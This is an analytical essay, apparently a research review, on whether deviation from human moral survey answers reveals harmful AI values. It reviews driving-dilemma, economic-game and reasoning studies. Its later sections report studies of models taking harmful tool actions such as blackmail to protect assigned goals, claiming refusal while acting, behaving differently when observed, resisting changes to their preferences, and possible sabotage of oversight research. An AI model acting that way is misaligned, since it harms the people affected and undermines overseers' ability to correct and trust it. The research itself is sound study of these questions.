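A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose shared influences point people towards the truth on three quarters of moral questions, where each person is right 60% of the time, and mislead them on the rest, where each is right 40% of the time. Each person is still right 55% of the time overall. The table compares this population with the two independent ones.

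| Each person's probability of being right | One person | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 on every question | 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.45 on every question | 45% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 on three quarters of questions, 0.40 on the rest | 55% | 74% | 75% |

When respondents share a bias, no sample size can raise the majority's accuracy above 75%, because on a quarter of the questions a larger sample only makes a wrong majority more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a revised theorem that agrees with this, under which even huge groups remain fallible if their shared circumstances sometimes mislead them. The survey results also can't be used to identify the misleading questions, because about 60% of respondents choose one answer and 40% choose the other whether the majority is right or wrong.

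A small panel of experts might judge more accurately than a larger group. This is consistent with the theorem, since adding less competent people to a group can lower its accuracy. But an evaluator would first have to identify the competent moral judges, and any proxy for moral competence, such as a university degree, could pick out the wrong people.

The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists independently of the vote, and it is controversial whether moral questions have such answers. A defender does not need to believe in moral facts that hold for every society, because a standard that a society had already constructed would be enough. However, the defender cannot use the theorem and also define harm as whatever the majority condemns, because the majority would then be right by definition and the theorem would be unnecessary.

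### Where a deviation is most telling

Consensus provides information that a bare majority does not. If 1,001 independent people were each right with probability 0.55, the winning answer would get about 55% of the votes and almost never more than 60%. When 98% of respondents give the same answer, either people are very good at judging the question or something they share is influencing nearly all of them in the same direction.

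Comparing societies helps to separate these explanations. People who speak different languages, follow different religions and live under different laws share fewer influences, so their agreement is harder to explain by local bias. Prohibitions on killing a child for amusement or torturing a stranger for no reason are shared across such societies about as widely as any moral judgment could be. Snoswell and colleagues think evaluators should generally give up looking for moral ground truth, but they make an exception for extreme cases.

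Premise 2 is therefore safest for these near-universal prohibitions. Approving of killing a child for amusement is much stronger evidence of a harmful value than taking the minority side in a 60/40 dispute about white lies, even if the two answers have similar deviation scores. Agreement across societies still doesn't prove that a norm is correct, since all people share some influences, including any universal psychological biases, and slavery was once widely accepted. The model's answer could also have an innocent explanation, such as a misread question.

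A test restricted to near-universal prohibitions would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful values. Most moral disagreements that matter in practice are about other things, and a model could pass the whole test while holding a harmful value about, for example, whom to believe in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if premise 4 is true and harmful values are much more common among large deviations than among small ones, most large deviations could still be harmless. This is because harmful values may be rare overall.

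Suppose evaluators examine 1,000 values, 20 of which are harmful. A test flags every value whose deviation exceeds a threshold. It catches 80% of the harmful values, which is 16, and wrongly flags 10% of the 980 harmless ones, which is 98. Only 16 of the 114 flags, or about 14%, are correct.

The flag is still strong evidence. It raises the chance that a value is harmful from 2% to 14%. Of the 886 unflagged values, 4 are harmful, which is less than 0.5%. A flagged value is therefore about 30 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, although six out of seven flags are false alarms.

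The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. All the figures are invented, and no one has measured the real ones.

| Harmful values per 1,000 | Harmful values caught | Harmless values flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 20 | 100% | 10% | 17% |
| 20 | 80% | 1% | 62% |
| 200 | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 2% |

Catching every harmful value barely helps, because the 98 false alarms remain. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% helps far more. The test then flags about 10 harmless values alongside the 16 harmful ones, so about 62% of flags are correct. An evaluator might get closer to this figure by flagging only answers that are more tolerant of cruelty than people's, or by limiting flags to near-universal prohibitions. Either change would probably also lower the share of harmful values the test catches.

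The proportion of values that are harmful matters just as much. If 200 of the 1,000 values were harmful, about two thirds of the original test's flags would be correct. A flag on a model deliberately trained to deceive people therefore deserves more weight than the same flag on a model with no such history.

In the last row, harmful and harmless values are equally likely to deviate, so Premise 4 is false and a flagged value is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. If harmful values were less likely to deviate than harmless ones, a flag would be evidence that a value was harmless. This could happen if most harmful values were prejudices copied from the population.

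### Predicting a judgment and deriving one

A model can depart from people's judgments for different reasons, and a deviation score does not distinguish between them. Kierans and colleagues describe two tasks that moral evaluations tend to conflate. In what they call the value problem, a model predicts how a population's judgments about a moral question are distributed. They write this as P(j | q, π), the probability of each judgment *j* given a question *q* and a population π. In the norm problem, the model gets a question and a moral theory, and it has to identify the morally relevant features of the case, apply the theory's principles to them and reach a judgment with a valid justification.

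Matching human moral judgments does not guarantee valid moral reasoning, or vice versa. Suppose 70% of respondents think a company may hire its owner's nephew over a better-qualified stranger. A model that accepts the hire in 70% of its answers matches the population exactly, even if it can give no valid argument for either answer. A second model rejects the hire every time, correctly deriving this from a principle of equal opportunity, and has a deviation of 0.7. A third model has the same deviation, but it rejects the hire every time only because it mistook the nephew for the owner.

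Kierans and colleagues argue that many benchmarks described as measuring moral reasoning actually measure how well a model predicts moral judgments. Their main example is moral foundations theory. A questionnaire based on it can show that a model treats harm as morally important. But a utilitarian and a Kantian both treat harm as important and may still reach opposite verdicts, because the utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone affected, while the Kantian forbids using a person merely as a means, whatever the total. Fairness is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean equal shares or shares in proportion to effort.

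Kierans and colleagues argue that the LLM Ethics Benchmark, which Jiao and colleagues published in 2025, lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what its makers intend it to measure. The benchmark defines moral reasoning as identifying dilemmas, weighing considerations and applying principles to reach justified conclusions. Its scoring, however, relies on patterns across the moral foundations, which do not specify how to apply any principle.

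Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and its table covers only nine benchmarks, chosen as representative. But it identifies a gap in the reasoning from deviation to harm. Evaluators who treat agreement with people as moral competence will treat disagreement as incompetence or worse, even though the model may have correctly applied a principle that the population rejects.

Testing whether a model's derivations are valid would not be enough to detect harm. A crude form of utilitarianism might imply that a surgeon should kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. A model could derive this conclusion without error, but acting on it would be a grave wrong. Comparing the model's conclusion with people's judgments would work better here, because most people condemn the killing. The evaluator also has to choose which moral theory to test, just as someone computing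 a deviation score has to choose a reference population.

### How psychiatry separates deviance from disorder

Psychiatrists have faced a similar question about when an unusual mind is disordered. *Mental Disorder* describes two diagnoses that treated disobedience as illness: "drapetomania", which doctors applied to enslaved Americans who wanted to escape, and "sluggish schizophrenia", which Soviet psychiatrists applied to political dissidents. It also describes the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer's argument against classing homosexuality as a disorder. Spitzer pointed out that many gay people were not distressed by it and functioned well in society, so it lacked the harmful consequences that disorders regularly had.

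Jerome Wakefield proposed a definition that excludes such cases, and restated it in *The concept of mental disorder* (2007). He defines a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction", a condition that harms the person who has it and results from the failure of some mental process to do what it evolved to do. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains why he requires both parts. Without the harm requirement, any departure from a scientific standard could count as a disorder, even in someone neither suffering nor impaired. Psychiatrists could also diagnose people for behavior that others merely disliked if society's disapproval were enough.

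A deviation score shows that a model's answers are unusual, but it establishes neither of Wakefield's conditions, because a model can give unusual answers while working as its developers intended and injuring no one. An evaluator who followed Wakefield's example would look for separate evidence of harm before calling an unusual value harmful.

The comparison has limits. Wakefield is concerned with harm to the person who has the condition, while the worry about AI is harm to others. Language models also have no evolved functions, although one could ask whether a model does what its developers designed it to do. Most importantly, Wakefield judges harm by the standards of the person's culture. *What are Mental Disorders?* explains that the amount of suffering considered excessive varies between periods and societies. Anyone who applied his definition to AI unchanged would again be using the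 reference population's standards to decide what is harmful.

### A reason to look, not a verdict

A defender of deviation scores can accept nearly all of these objections and still treat a flag as a reason to look more closely at a value, much as a positive screening test is a reason to do a biopsy. In the first base-rate example, evaluators who investigated values at random would have to examine 50 to find one harmful one. If they investigated only flagged values, they would find one in about every seven, which would greatly reduce their work even though most flags are false alarms.

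A second test can then remove many of the errors. Suppose closer investigation identifies 90% of the harmful values among the 114 flags and wrongly labels 5% of the harmless ones as harmful. About 14 harmful values and 5 harmless ones would remain flagged, so roughly three quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. The second test would still miss the 4 harmful values that the deviation score never flagged, so a low score should not clear a model.

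An evaluator investigating an unusual answer has to consider more than how unusual it is. They could work out who would be injured or wronged if the model acted on the value the answer expresses, test in a simulated task whether the model does act on it, and ask the model for its reasons. Snoswell and colleagues propose judging a model by whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, its reasons are adequate, it treats similar cases alike and its mistakes are reasonable. But the reasons a model states may not have produced its verdict, and Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers they surveyed had tested whether they did.

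The calculation also assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the evaluators showed the flagged answers to a panel drawn from the surveyed population. Panelists who shared that population's prejudice against interreligious marriage would condemn the model that accepts it, and the evaluators could mistake this agreement with the deviation score for independent confirmation.

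## Deviations that are harmless or beneficial

A model can deviate from human moral norms without having harmful values. It may weigh two considerations differently from most people when either weighting is acceptable, or apply people's own principles more consistently than they do. It may keep to a stricter standard than most people meet, or follow one that suits an AI system but not a person. Some of the clearest evidence comes from self-driving cars, because Germany has published rules for choices that the Moral Machine experiment also put to the public.

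### A rule that contradicts the public

Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member commission, including philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and car industry executives, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules. In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. Rule 7 requires cars to accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people.

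The public's choices agree with Rule 7 but not with Rule 9. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) found that the probability of participants sparing a character was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. The four characters they spared most were the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman. Awad and colleagues acknowledge the clash with Rule 9 and do not think policymakers must side with the public. But they warn that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children.

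A model that follows Rule 9 therefore deviates from the public by about 0.5 on age. The table expresses the rules as effects, where 1 means the feature always determines the car's choice and 0 means the car must ignore it. The other figures are approximate values from bin Ahmad and Takemoto.

| Effect | German rules | Public | Most GPT-4o models (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
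| Young over old | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fit over unfit | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Women over men | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The GPT-4o models differ from the public on three of these features, and each difference brings them closer to the rules. A model that followed the rules exactly on all four, ignored social status and otherwise matched the public would have a Moral Machine distance of about 0.74. The GPT-4 version closest to people had a distance of 0.6, even though the GPT-4 models strongly prefer to spare women. An evaluator who preferred the smaller distance would therefore choose a model that selects victims by sex over one that does not. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) had already noted that several early models' strong preference for sparing women conflicts with the German guidelines.

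A model's deviation of 0.5 on age is not a good reason to suspect a harmful value, because reasonable people defend equal treatment. An official rule can be mistaken, and someone defending the public's view could argue that a child has more years of life to lose. But the commission's Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations, which would presumably include comparing victims' remaining years.

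### What the public says when equality is an option

The conflict may partly result from the Moral Machine's forced choices, which did not let respondents choose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some respondents had to choose which group a car should save, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among respondents who had to pick one sex, 87.7% spared the women, but 97.9% of those who could opt for equal treatment did so. About 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally when given that option.

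In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the two unequal options mentioned killing while the equal option did not. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the equal option less attractively. Bigman and Gray had tried a less favorable wording in a second study, where large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, but support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

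The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from 585,531 participants who had set sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most still favored the young, so the evidence on age remains mixed. A model that ignores age could deviate from public opinion in one survey and match it in another.

### Differences of emphasis and consistency

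The effect for species is a difference of emphasis. People and GPT-4o models both tend to save humans over pets, but the models do so more reliably, which raises their deviation score without suggesting any danger to people. Kirgis found that models give more weight to care and less to loyalty than Americans do. This may be another such difference, unless the model neglects loyalty that someone has a right to.

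A model could be more consistent than people about social status. Moral Machine participants tended to spare high-status characters in the dilemmas, but when they then stated their preferences on sliders, they most often said that status should make no difference. Each slider started near the position implied by the person's earlier choices, so participants who moved the status slider to the midpoint were correcting those choices. The researchers suspect that the choices reflected an implicit bias that participants would not want a car to act on.

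A model that ignored status would deviate from these people's choices by about 0.3 but follow the principle they stated. The deviation would nearly disappear if the evaluator used the slider answers as the standard instead. But a model could also be more consistent than people by applying a bad principle without the exceptions they make, so the evaluator has to examine the principle too.

### Stricter standards than people keep

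People often fall short of standards they accept. Economists study this with games such as the dictator game, in which one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. The first player ends up with the most money by giving nothing.

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024) compared two versions of ChatGPT with 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the dictator game and five other games on a teaching platform. Each chatbot played each role 30 times. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. A significant share of people gave nothing, but the chatbots always gave something, and the GPT-4 version always gave exactly half. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. In the first round, 45%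 of people cooperated, while both chatbots cooperated more than three quarters of the time.

These chatbots deviated from what people do, but they may have come closer to what people think one should do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports how people rated possible gifts in the dictator game. Ratings were lowest for giving nothing and rose with each additional unit up to 5. This peak was the same whether a human or a language model made the decision. A model that gives 5 therefore departs from the statistical norm but meets the prescriptive one. However, the raters were not the students in Mei and colleagues' sample, so the two studies do not show that those students fell short of their own standard.

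The chatbots also had no money to lose, since Mei and colleagues could only ask how they would play. The models date from 2023, and newer studies suggest that instructions strongly affect behavior. *Benevolent Dictators* (2025) proposes testing models in dictator games under varied system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model's task. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) examines the ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. In a small check of recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 was given a "selfless" belief that called for keeping at most 30% of the money, and under several conditions it kept none. This shows how generous a model can be when instructed, but not how it would divide money without an instruction.

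### Standards that fit the system's role

A person may reasonably help a friend before a stranger. An assistant that serves the public has a different role, and it would wrong other users if it gave better medical advice to those it had known longer. A model that answered "not for me" when a survey asked whether favoring friends is acceptable could deviate from most respondents without disagreeing with them about how people should behave.

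The German commission distinguishes between drivers and programmed cars in a similar way. Under Rule 8, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court can consider the circumstances afterwards. The commission doubts that anyone can turn such judgments into general instructions for a car in advance. Programmers may therefore have to follow a stricter rule than a court would apply to a driver in an emergency.

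Evaluators should not assume that an assistant's role excuses every deviation. Kirgis asked models to judge people's disloyalty, not to say how loyal an assistant should be, so the assistant's role cannot by itself explain lenient answers. In the dictator game, ratings peaked at the same gift for humans and language models, so people did not seem to want different standards for the two.

### Preferring answers that people do not give

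If a model's unusual answers were better than people's, people might recognize this. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) tested whether people agree more with moral judgments from models or from other people. It used 60 scenarios from earlier psychological research. Some had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, or personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

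Thirty people answered each scenario with a yes or no and a written justification. Two early OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, each answered every scenario 30 times. Both models approved of the proposed action much more often in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones. People showed a smaller difference, which did not meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance.

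A separate group of 230 people then read samples of these answers. For each one, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. Their average agreement across those last two questions was higher for the models in personal dilemmas and higher for humans in scenarios without moral stakes. There was no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas. The study is therefore evidence that people prefer these models' answers to personal dilemmas, but not that they prefer the models' morality in general.

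Raters identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. In every kind of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written. This bias persisted after the researchers used GPT-3.5 to shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors, which reduced correct identification to below 60%. So raters could favor the models' answers in personal dilemmas while tending to reject answers they attributed to AI. Garcia and colleagues suggest that some raters may have attributed answers they liked to humans, so agreement may have influenced their guesses as well as the reverse.

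The raters never answered the dilemmas themselves, so the study cannot show that any individual prefers moral answers they would not give. People may also recognize a good justification without being able to write one. Garcia and colleagues propose that the models' answers seemed more deliberate, although neither an answer's length nor its typing errors predicted agreement.

Raters' preference for a model's answers could also come partly from how consistently it gives the majority view. Suppose 70% of people reject an action and 30% accept it. Two people picked at random agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A model that always rejects the action agrees with a random person with probability 0.7. Its deviation score is 0.3, yet people agree with it more often than with one another. Raters could therefore prefer its answers even if it has no moral insight that they lack. This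 can't explain why raters preferred human answers in scenarios without moral stakes, but it shows that raters can prefer a model that deviates from human norms.

### When apparent benefits are harmful

The generosity that looks admirable in the dictator game could make an AI agent a poor representative for someone else. Mei and colleagues found that the chatbots' choices best fitted a goal of maximizing the average of both players' payoffs. Suppose an agent with that goal negotiates the price of a used car for a buyer. Lowering the price by $500 saves the buyer exactly what it costs the seller, so the average stays the same and the agent has no reason to ask for the reduction.

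A University of Michigan article by Jared Wadley suggests that knowing about ChatGPT's altruism could increase trust in using it for negotiation, dispute resolution or caregiving. Concern for both sides suits a mediator, but an agent bargaining for one side should give that side's interests more weight. An evaluator who recorded only that the model was kinder than average would miss this difference.

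Caution can also do harm. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto note that models' strong preferences for safety partly agree with the German rules, but they worry that extreme preferences could lead to poor decisions in complicated traffic. A model might instead refuse to choose. In Takemoto's study, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave almost no valid answers to the driving dilemmas. A chatbot can decline a question about an accident, but a car whose brakes have failed will hit someone even if its software makes no choice.

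Raters' approval does not settle whether a deviation is beneficial, because it is itself a survey judgment. Raters can share the reference population's prejudices, and they can reject a sound answer because they suspect that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues suspect that training towards socially accepted answers made the newer model's responses less varied. If so, raters may approve of its answers because it was trained to give accepted ones, whether or not they are right.

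### Telling false alarms from true ones

An evaluator can start by working out whom an unusual answer would affect if the model acted on it, but must then defend a standard for deciding which effects are wrong, such as equal treatment or a duty to a client. A car that ignores pedestrians' ages denies the young an advantage that the public would give them, but it also avoids selecting the old to die. Giving away half of a client's money harms the client unless the client agreed to it.

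The model's answers to related questions can show whether it follows the standard at all. In the driving study, age and gender had almost no effect on the choices of the small model Vicuna 7B, as Rule 9 requires. But it also showed almost no preference for saving humans over pets. A model that answered at random would produce the same pattern. An evaluator who looked only at age could mistake the lack of an effect for a commitment to equality.

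Asking a model for its reasons can reveal other mistakes. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, slightly favored saving the smaller group in the driving dilemmas. When Takemoto asked it to justify such choices, it often replied that fewer people would die. That reason matches what most people value, so the model may have misread the scenario. If so, its choices would not be a sign of harmful values, though a car that made the same mistake would still kill more people.

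The evaluator should also vary the circumstances while keeping the moral question the same. Mei and colleagues found that the chatbots became significantly more generous when told that a third party would observe their choices. A test of generosity could compare what an agent does when observed and unobserved, and how it treats its own notional money and a client's. If the agent gave away the client's money as freely as its own, the evaluator should flag its generosity as a possible sign of harmful values, even though it looked beneficial in the original game.

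## Harmful values that a comparison with human answers misses

A model can have a harmful value and still get a low deviation score if it reached the same answers as people for bad reasons, if no question touched on the value, or if it acts differently from how it answers. The harmful value can also make its answers match, if the reference population shares that value.

### The same verdict on different grounds

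Suppose a model's answer matches the human answer that a car dealer should not lie to a customer about faulty brakes, so the deviation is zero. People's reason is that the customer could be injured, and the model's is that the customer could sue. If no one could trace an accident to the dealer, people would still condemn the lie, but the model's verdict would change if it really depended on the risk of a lawsuit. A test that included only the first case would miss this difference.

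Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the verdicts of people and models and the reasons they gave. They took 500 short cases from the ETHICS benchmark, 100 from each of its five parts. In the commonsense part, annotators said whether an action was wrong and, if so, which of ten principles it violated, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. They judged whether an excuse was reasonable, and why, in the deontology part, which concerns duties, and did the same for someone's expectation in the justice part. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and seven models followed the same instructions.

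The three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the human majority's verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals. Each case had three yes-or-no verdicts, so 88.1% agreement between pairs means the annotators split two to one on about 18% of cases, and the average annotator sided with the majority about 94% of the time. The 94% figure is inflated because the annotators' own verdicts helped form the majority. By either comparison, a score based on verdicts would make the models look fairly ordinary.

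For the principles, Machidon and colleagues calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles both respondents chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If a person cites harm and truthfulness and a model cites harm and respect, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is 1/3. For questions where respondents picked a single reason, the researchers calculated how often two respondents picked the same one.

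| Grounds compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Deontology principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Assessment of the excuse (same reason) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice (same reason) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The gap between people and models is modest. Agreement between a person and a model is 83% to 89% as high as agreement between two people, and people often cite different principles from one another. The person-model figures combine the frontier models with four open ones, so the gap for the frontier models alone could be smaller or larger. Machidon and colleagues also give no margins of error for these figures. All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so a more varied group might have disagreed with one another more.

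The kinds of reasons models prefer are stronger evidence that they differ from humans. In one case, someone says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. The annotators and the models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the deontology cases, the annotators' most common assessment was "irrelevant" (38%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Annotators also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle in these cases, and models cited it far less.

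Having different reasons from people is not necessarily harmful, and objecting to car theft is reasonable. A model that gave promises too little weight could wrong people who relied on its commitments, but this study did not test whether any model would break a promise. Machidon and colleagues also caution that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Their results do show that verdicts are a poor guide to stated reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the majority's verdicts almost equally often, but Gemini's reasons differed from people's considerably more than Claude's did.

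### Questions that surveys of people leave out

Surveys of human morality cover topics such as lying, loyalty and fairness, but seldom include questions about disabling a monitoring system, resisting being switched off or acquiring more computing power than a task requires. A model could have harmful values in any of these areas and still match human answers to every survey question. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar concern that Schwartz's theory of values, which psychologists developed and validated for people, may not capture what is distinctive about language models.

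Researchers can write questions for machines, but then they often have no human answers to compare with the machines' answers. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, began with 1,040 yes-or-no questions about AI risks, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each into ten detailed dilemmas, and used a random sample of 3,000. The dilemmas cover seven kinds of risky behavior, including deception, power seeking and self-preservation. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI, which is developing medical treatments, has been manipulating its results. Reporting this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

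Chiu and colleagues ranked 16 values by how often each model's choices in dilemmas favored them. They took the values from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. Human annotators rated how well the value labels fitted the choices in 150 dilemmas, but were not asked in this check to resolve the dilemmas themselves. Care was among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without human choices for comparison, it is impossible to tell which pair of models deviates from people.

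An evaluator who put such dilemmas to people would have to decide what to ask them. Asking what an AI system should do would measure people's expectations of machines, as in the study that had people rate language models' gifts in the dictator game. Asking what respondents would do if they were the AI might measure their own attachment to life and freedom. Many respondents will also never have thought about how an AI system should treat its overseers, so their answers could depend heavily on the wording.

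Some evaluations avoid the problem by judging behavior directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. The model has to improve, change or monitor another AI model, and it could sabotage the work by doing it badly. Other language models grade the results using descriptions of good and poor work for each scenario, and people review the transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute found no confirmed sabotage. The graders do not need to know how often a human researcher would sabotage the same task, since sabotage is harmful however common it is.

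### Harmful values that people share

People commonly want to survive, keep their convictions and influence what happens around them. These wishes are mostly harmless in a person, but in an AI system they could make it harder for developers to correct a mistake in its training. On questions about self-preservation, a model could therefore get a low deviation score because it shares the human wish to survive, which is the disposition the evaluator should worry about.

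*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much models valued various outcomes, including futures in which their own preferences had changed. The researchers checked whether a model valued a future less when it reversed the model's current preferences more severely, and found that larger models were less accepting of such changes. They stress that this does not show that present models actively resist modification. They did not compare the models with people, but many people would probably also dislike having someone else rewrite their values. If so, moving closer to human answers would make a model less willing to accept correction.

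A comparison with human answers also misses ordinary prejudices that most respondents share, such as judging a mother who leaves work early for her children more harshly than a father who does the same. Such a bias may do more damage in a model than in any one respondent. A biased manager affects one team, and a colleague with different views may offset the effect. If hundreds of companies use the same model to assess employees, it could disadvantage mothers at all of them. Whole societies have also shared much graver moral errors, which a comparison with their members would miss too.

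### Answers that do not predict conduct

People's answers to questionnaires often predict other things about them. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) tested whether the same is true of eight open models. Each model completed a long and a short questionnaire about values, and a long and a short one about personality. The researchers then measured the probability that each model assigned to five prewritten replies to each of 104 real requests from chatbot conversations and advice forums.

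In earlier research, 681 people had completed questionnaires about their values and traits and rated how closely these replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who scored higher on benevolence tended to identify with it more. Song and colleagues could therefore rank a model's values in two ways, by its questionnaire answers and by the replies it was most likely to produce.

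The two questionnaires about values produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, and the correlation for the two personality questionnaires was 0.77. Rankings based on replies matched the questionnaires much less closely, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.28 for values and 0.26 and 0.11 for personality. In all eight models, power (having status and control over others) was more prominent in the replies than on the long questionnaire. The long questionnaire therefore understated a value that safety evaluators have particular reason to watch.

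Song and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with, which suggests that the weak correlations did not arise because the replies measured something different from the questionnaires. The models could often identify what a questionnaire item was meant to measure, but could rarely do this for the replies. When the researchers rewrote the personality items to make their purpose less obvious, all eight models became less consistent across items about the same trait, so some of their apparent consistency had come from recognizing what the items were about.

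The study concerns broad values and personality rather than moral verdicts. Also, the probability a model gives a prewritten reply only partly indicates what it would write itself. The prewritten replies were plausible, though. When the researchers ranked each set of five together with ten replies the model had generated, the best of the five typically came fourth out of 15.

Chiu and colleagues found a similar mismatch. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, and compared the resulting rankings with those based on the models' choices in their dilemmas. The correlations were slightly negative, at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth out of 16 when asked about it directly, but first in their choices. However, these choices were still answers to hypothetical questions.

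In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had four models label whether advice in a given situation should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten values, then write the advice. Another language model judged which values the advice supported. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match between the two, GPT-4o scored 0.453, compared with 0.303 for random labels. This method may exaggerate the mismatch, because it treats advice that omits a value as neutral towards it. A short reply could leave out tradition simply because there was no reason to mention it, even if the model favors tradition in principle.

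### The same conflict as a choice and as a tool call

Language models increasingly work as agents, using software tools to send messages, search files or change settings. To use a tool, the model writes a structured command, called a tool call, which software carries out. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studied whether one open model from 2024, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, makes the same decision when it has to call a tool as when it has to state a choice.

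Jaipersaud and Creager combined 14 goals with 18 harms to create 252 conflicts, in which the model could achieve its goal only by doing the harm. In one, it can prevent a regional hospital from closing only by threatening to reveal a person's affair. They wrote fictional scenarios for 94 of the conflicts and changed how the model had to respond while keeping each scenario the same.

| How the model responds | Harmful responses |
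|---|---|
| Picks one of two labeled options | 37.5% |
| Describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Calls one of five tools | 73.8% |

The first figure is the average probability that the model assigned to the harmful option. For the other two, Jaipersaud and Creager collected ten responses to each conflict, and another language model classified them. The sentence and tool-call figures are therefore more comparable, and they differ by 26 percentage points. This is not only because the model reached a decision more often when it used tools. Among responses that either did the harm or refused, 52% were harmful in sentences and 85% in tool calls.

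This could seriously mislead an evaluator who used only stated choices. Suppose that, in each of the 94 conflicts, the share of people who picked the harmful option matched the model's probability of picking it. Its deviation score would be zero. But if the evaluator compared the model's tool calls with the same human answers, the average deviation would be at least 0.738 − 0.375, or about 0.36.

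Stated choices sometimes predicted the model's actions well. In a simpler test without fictional scenarios, the model gave its choice and then immediately made a tool call. It took the harmful action 98% of the time after choosing it, and 3% of the time after refusing. Using tools also did not always lead to more harm. In a simulated mailbox where the model had to find the relevant facts in emails, only 2.8% of runs ended in the harmful action, but only about 13% ended in a refusal. In the other 84%, the model did neither.

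A model can refuse a request in words and still carry it out with a tool call in the same response. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that open models did this in 33.6% of the cases where they made a harmful tool call. An evaluator who read only the text would have recorded these cases as refusals.

Training can also make a model's answers more acceptable without changing its conduct to match, and a model that recognizes a test may answer differently. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on psychological testing of models, reports that larger and more heavily aligned models generally score higher on socially desirable qualities.

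### Whether comparing reasons would repair the measure

A defender of deviation scores could propose comparing the model's reasons, as well as its verdicts, with people's. In the car dealer example, this would reveal the problem if the model's stated objection was the lawsuit. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, one of its researchers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere make a broader case for looking beyond verdicts in a *Nature* paper. The researchers think that evidence of moral competence, meaning that a model responds to the right moral considerations, is probably the best evidence that it will behave well across many situations.

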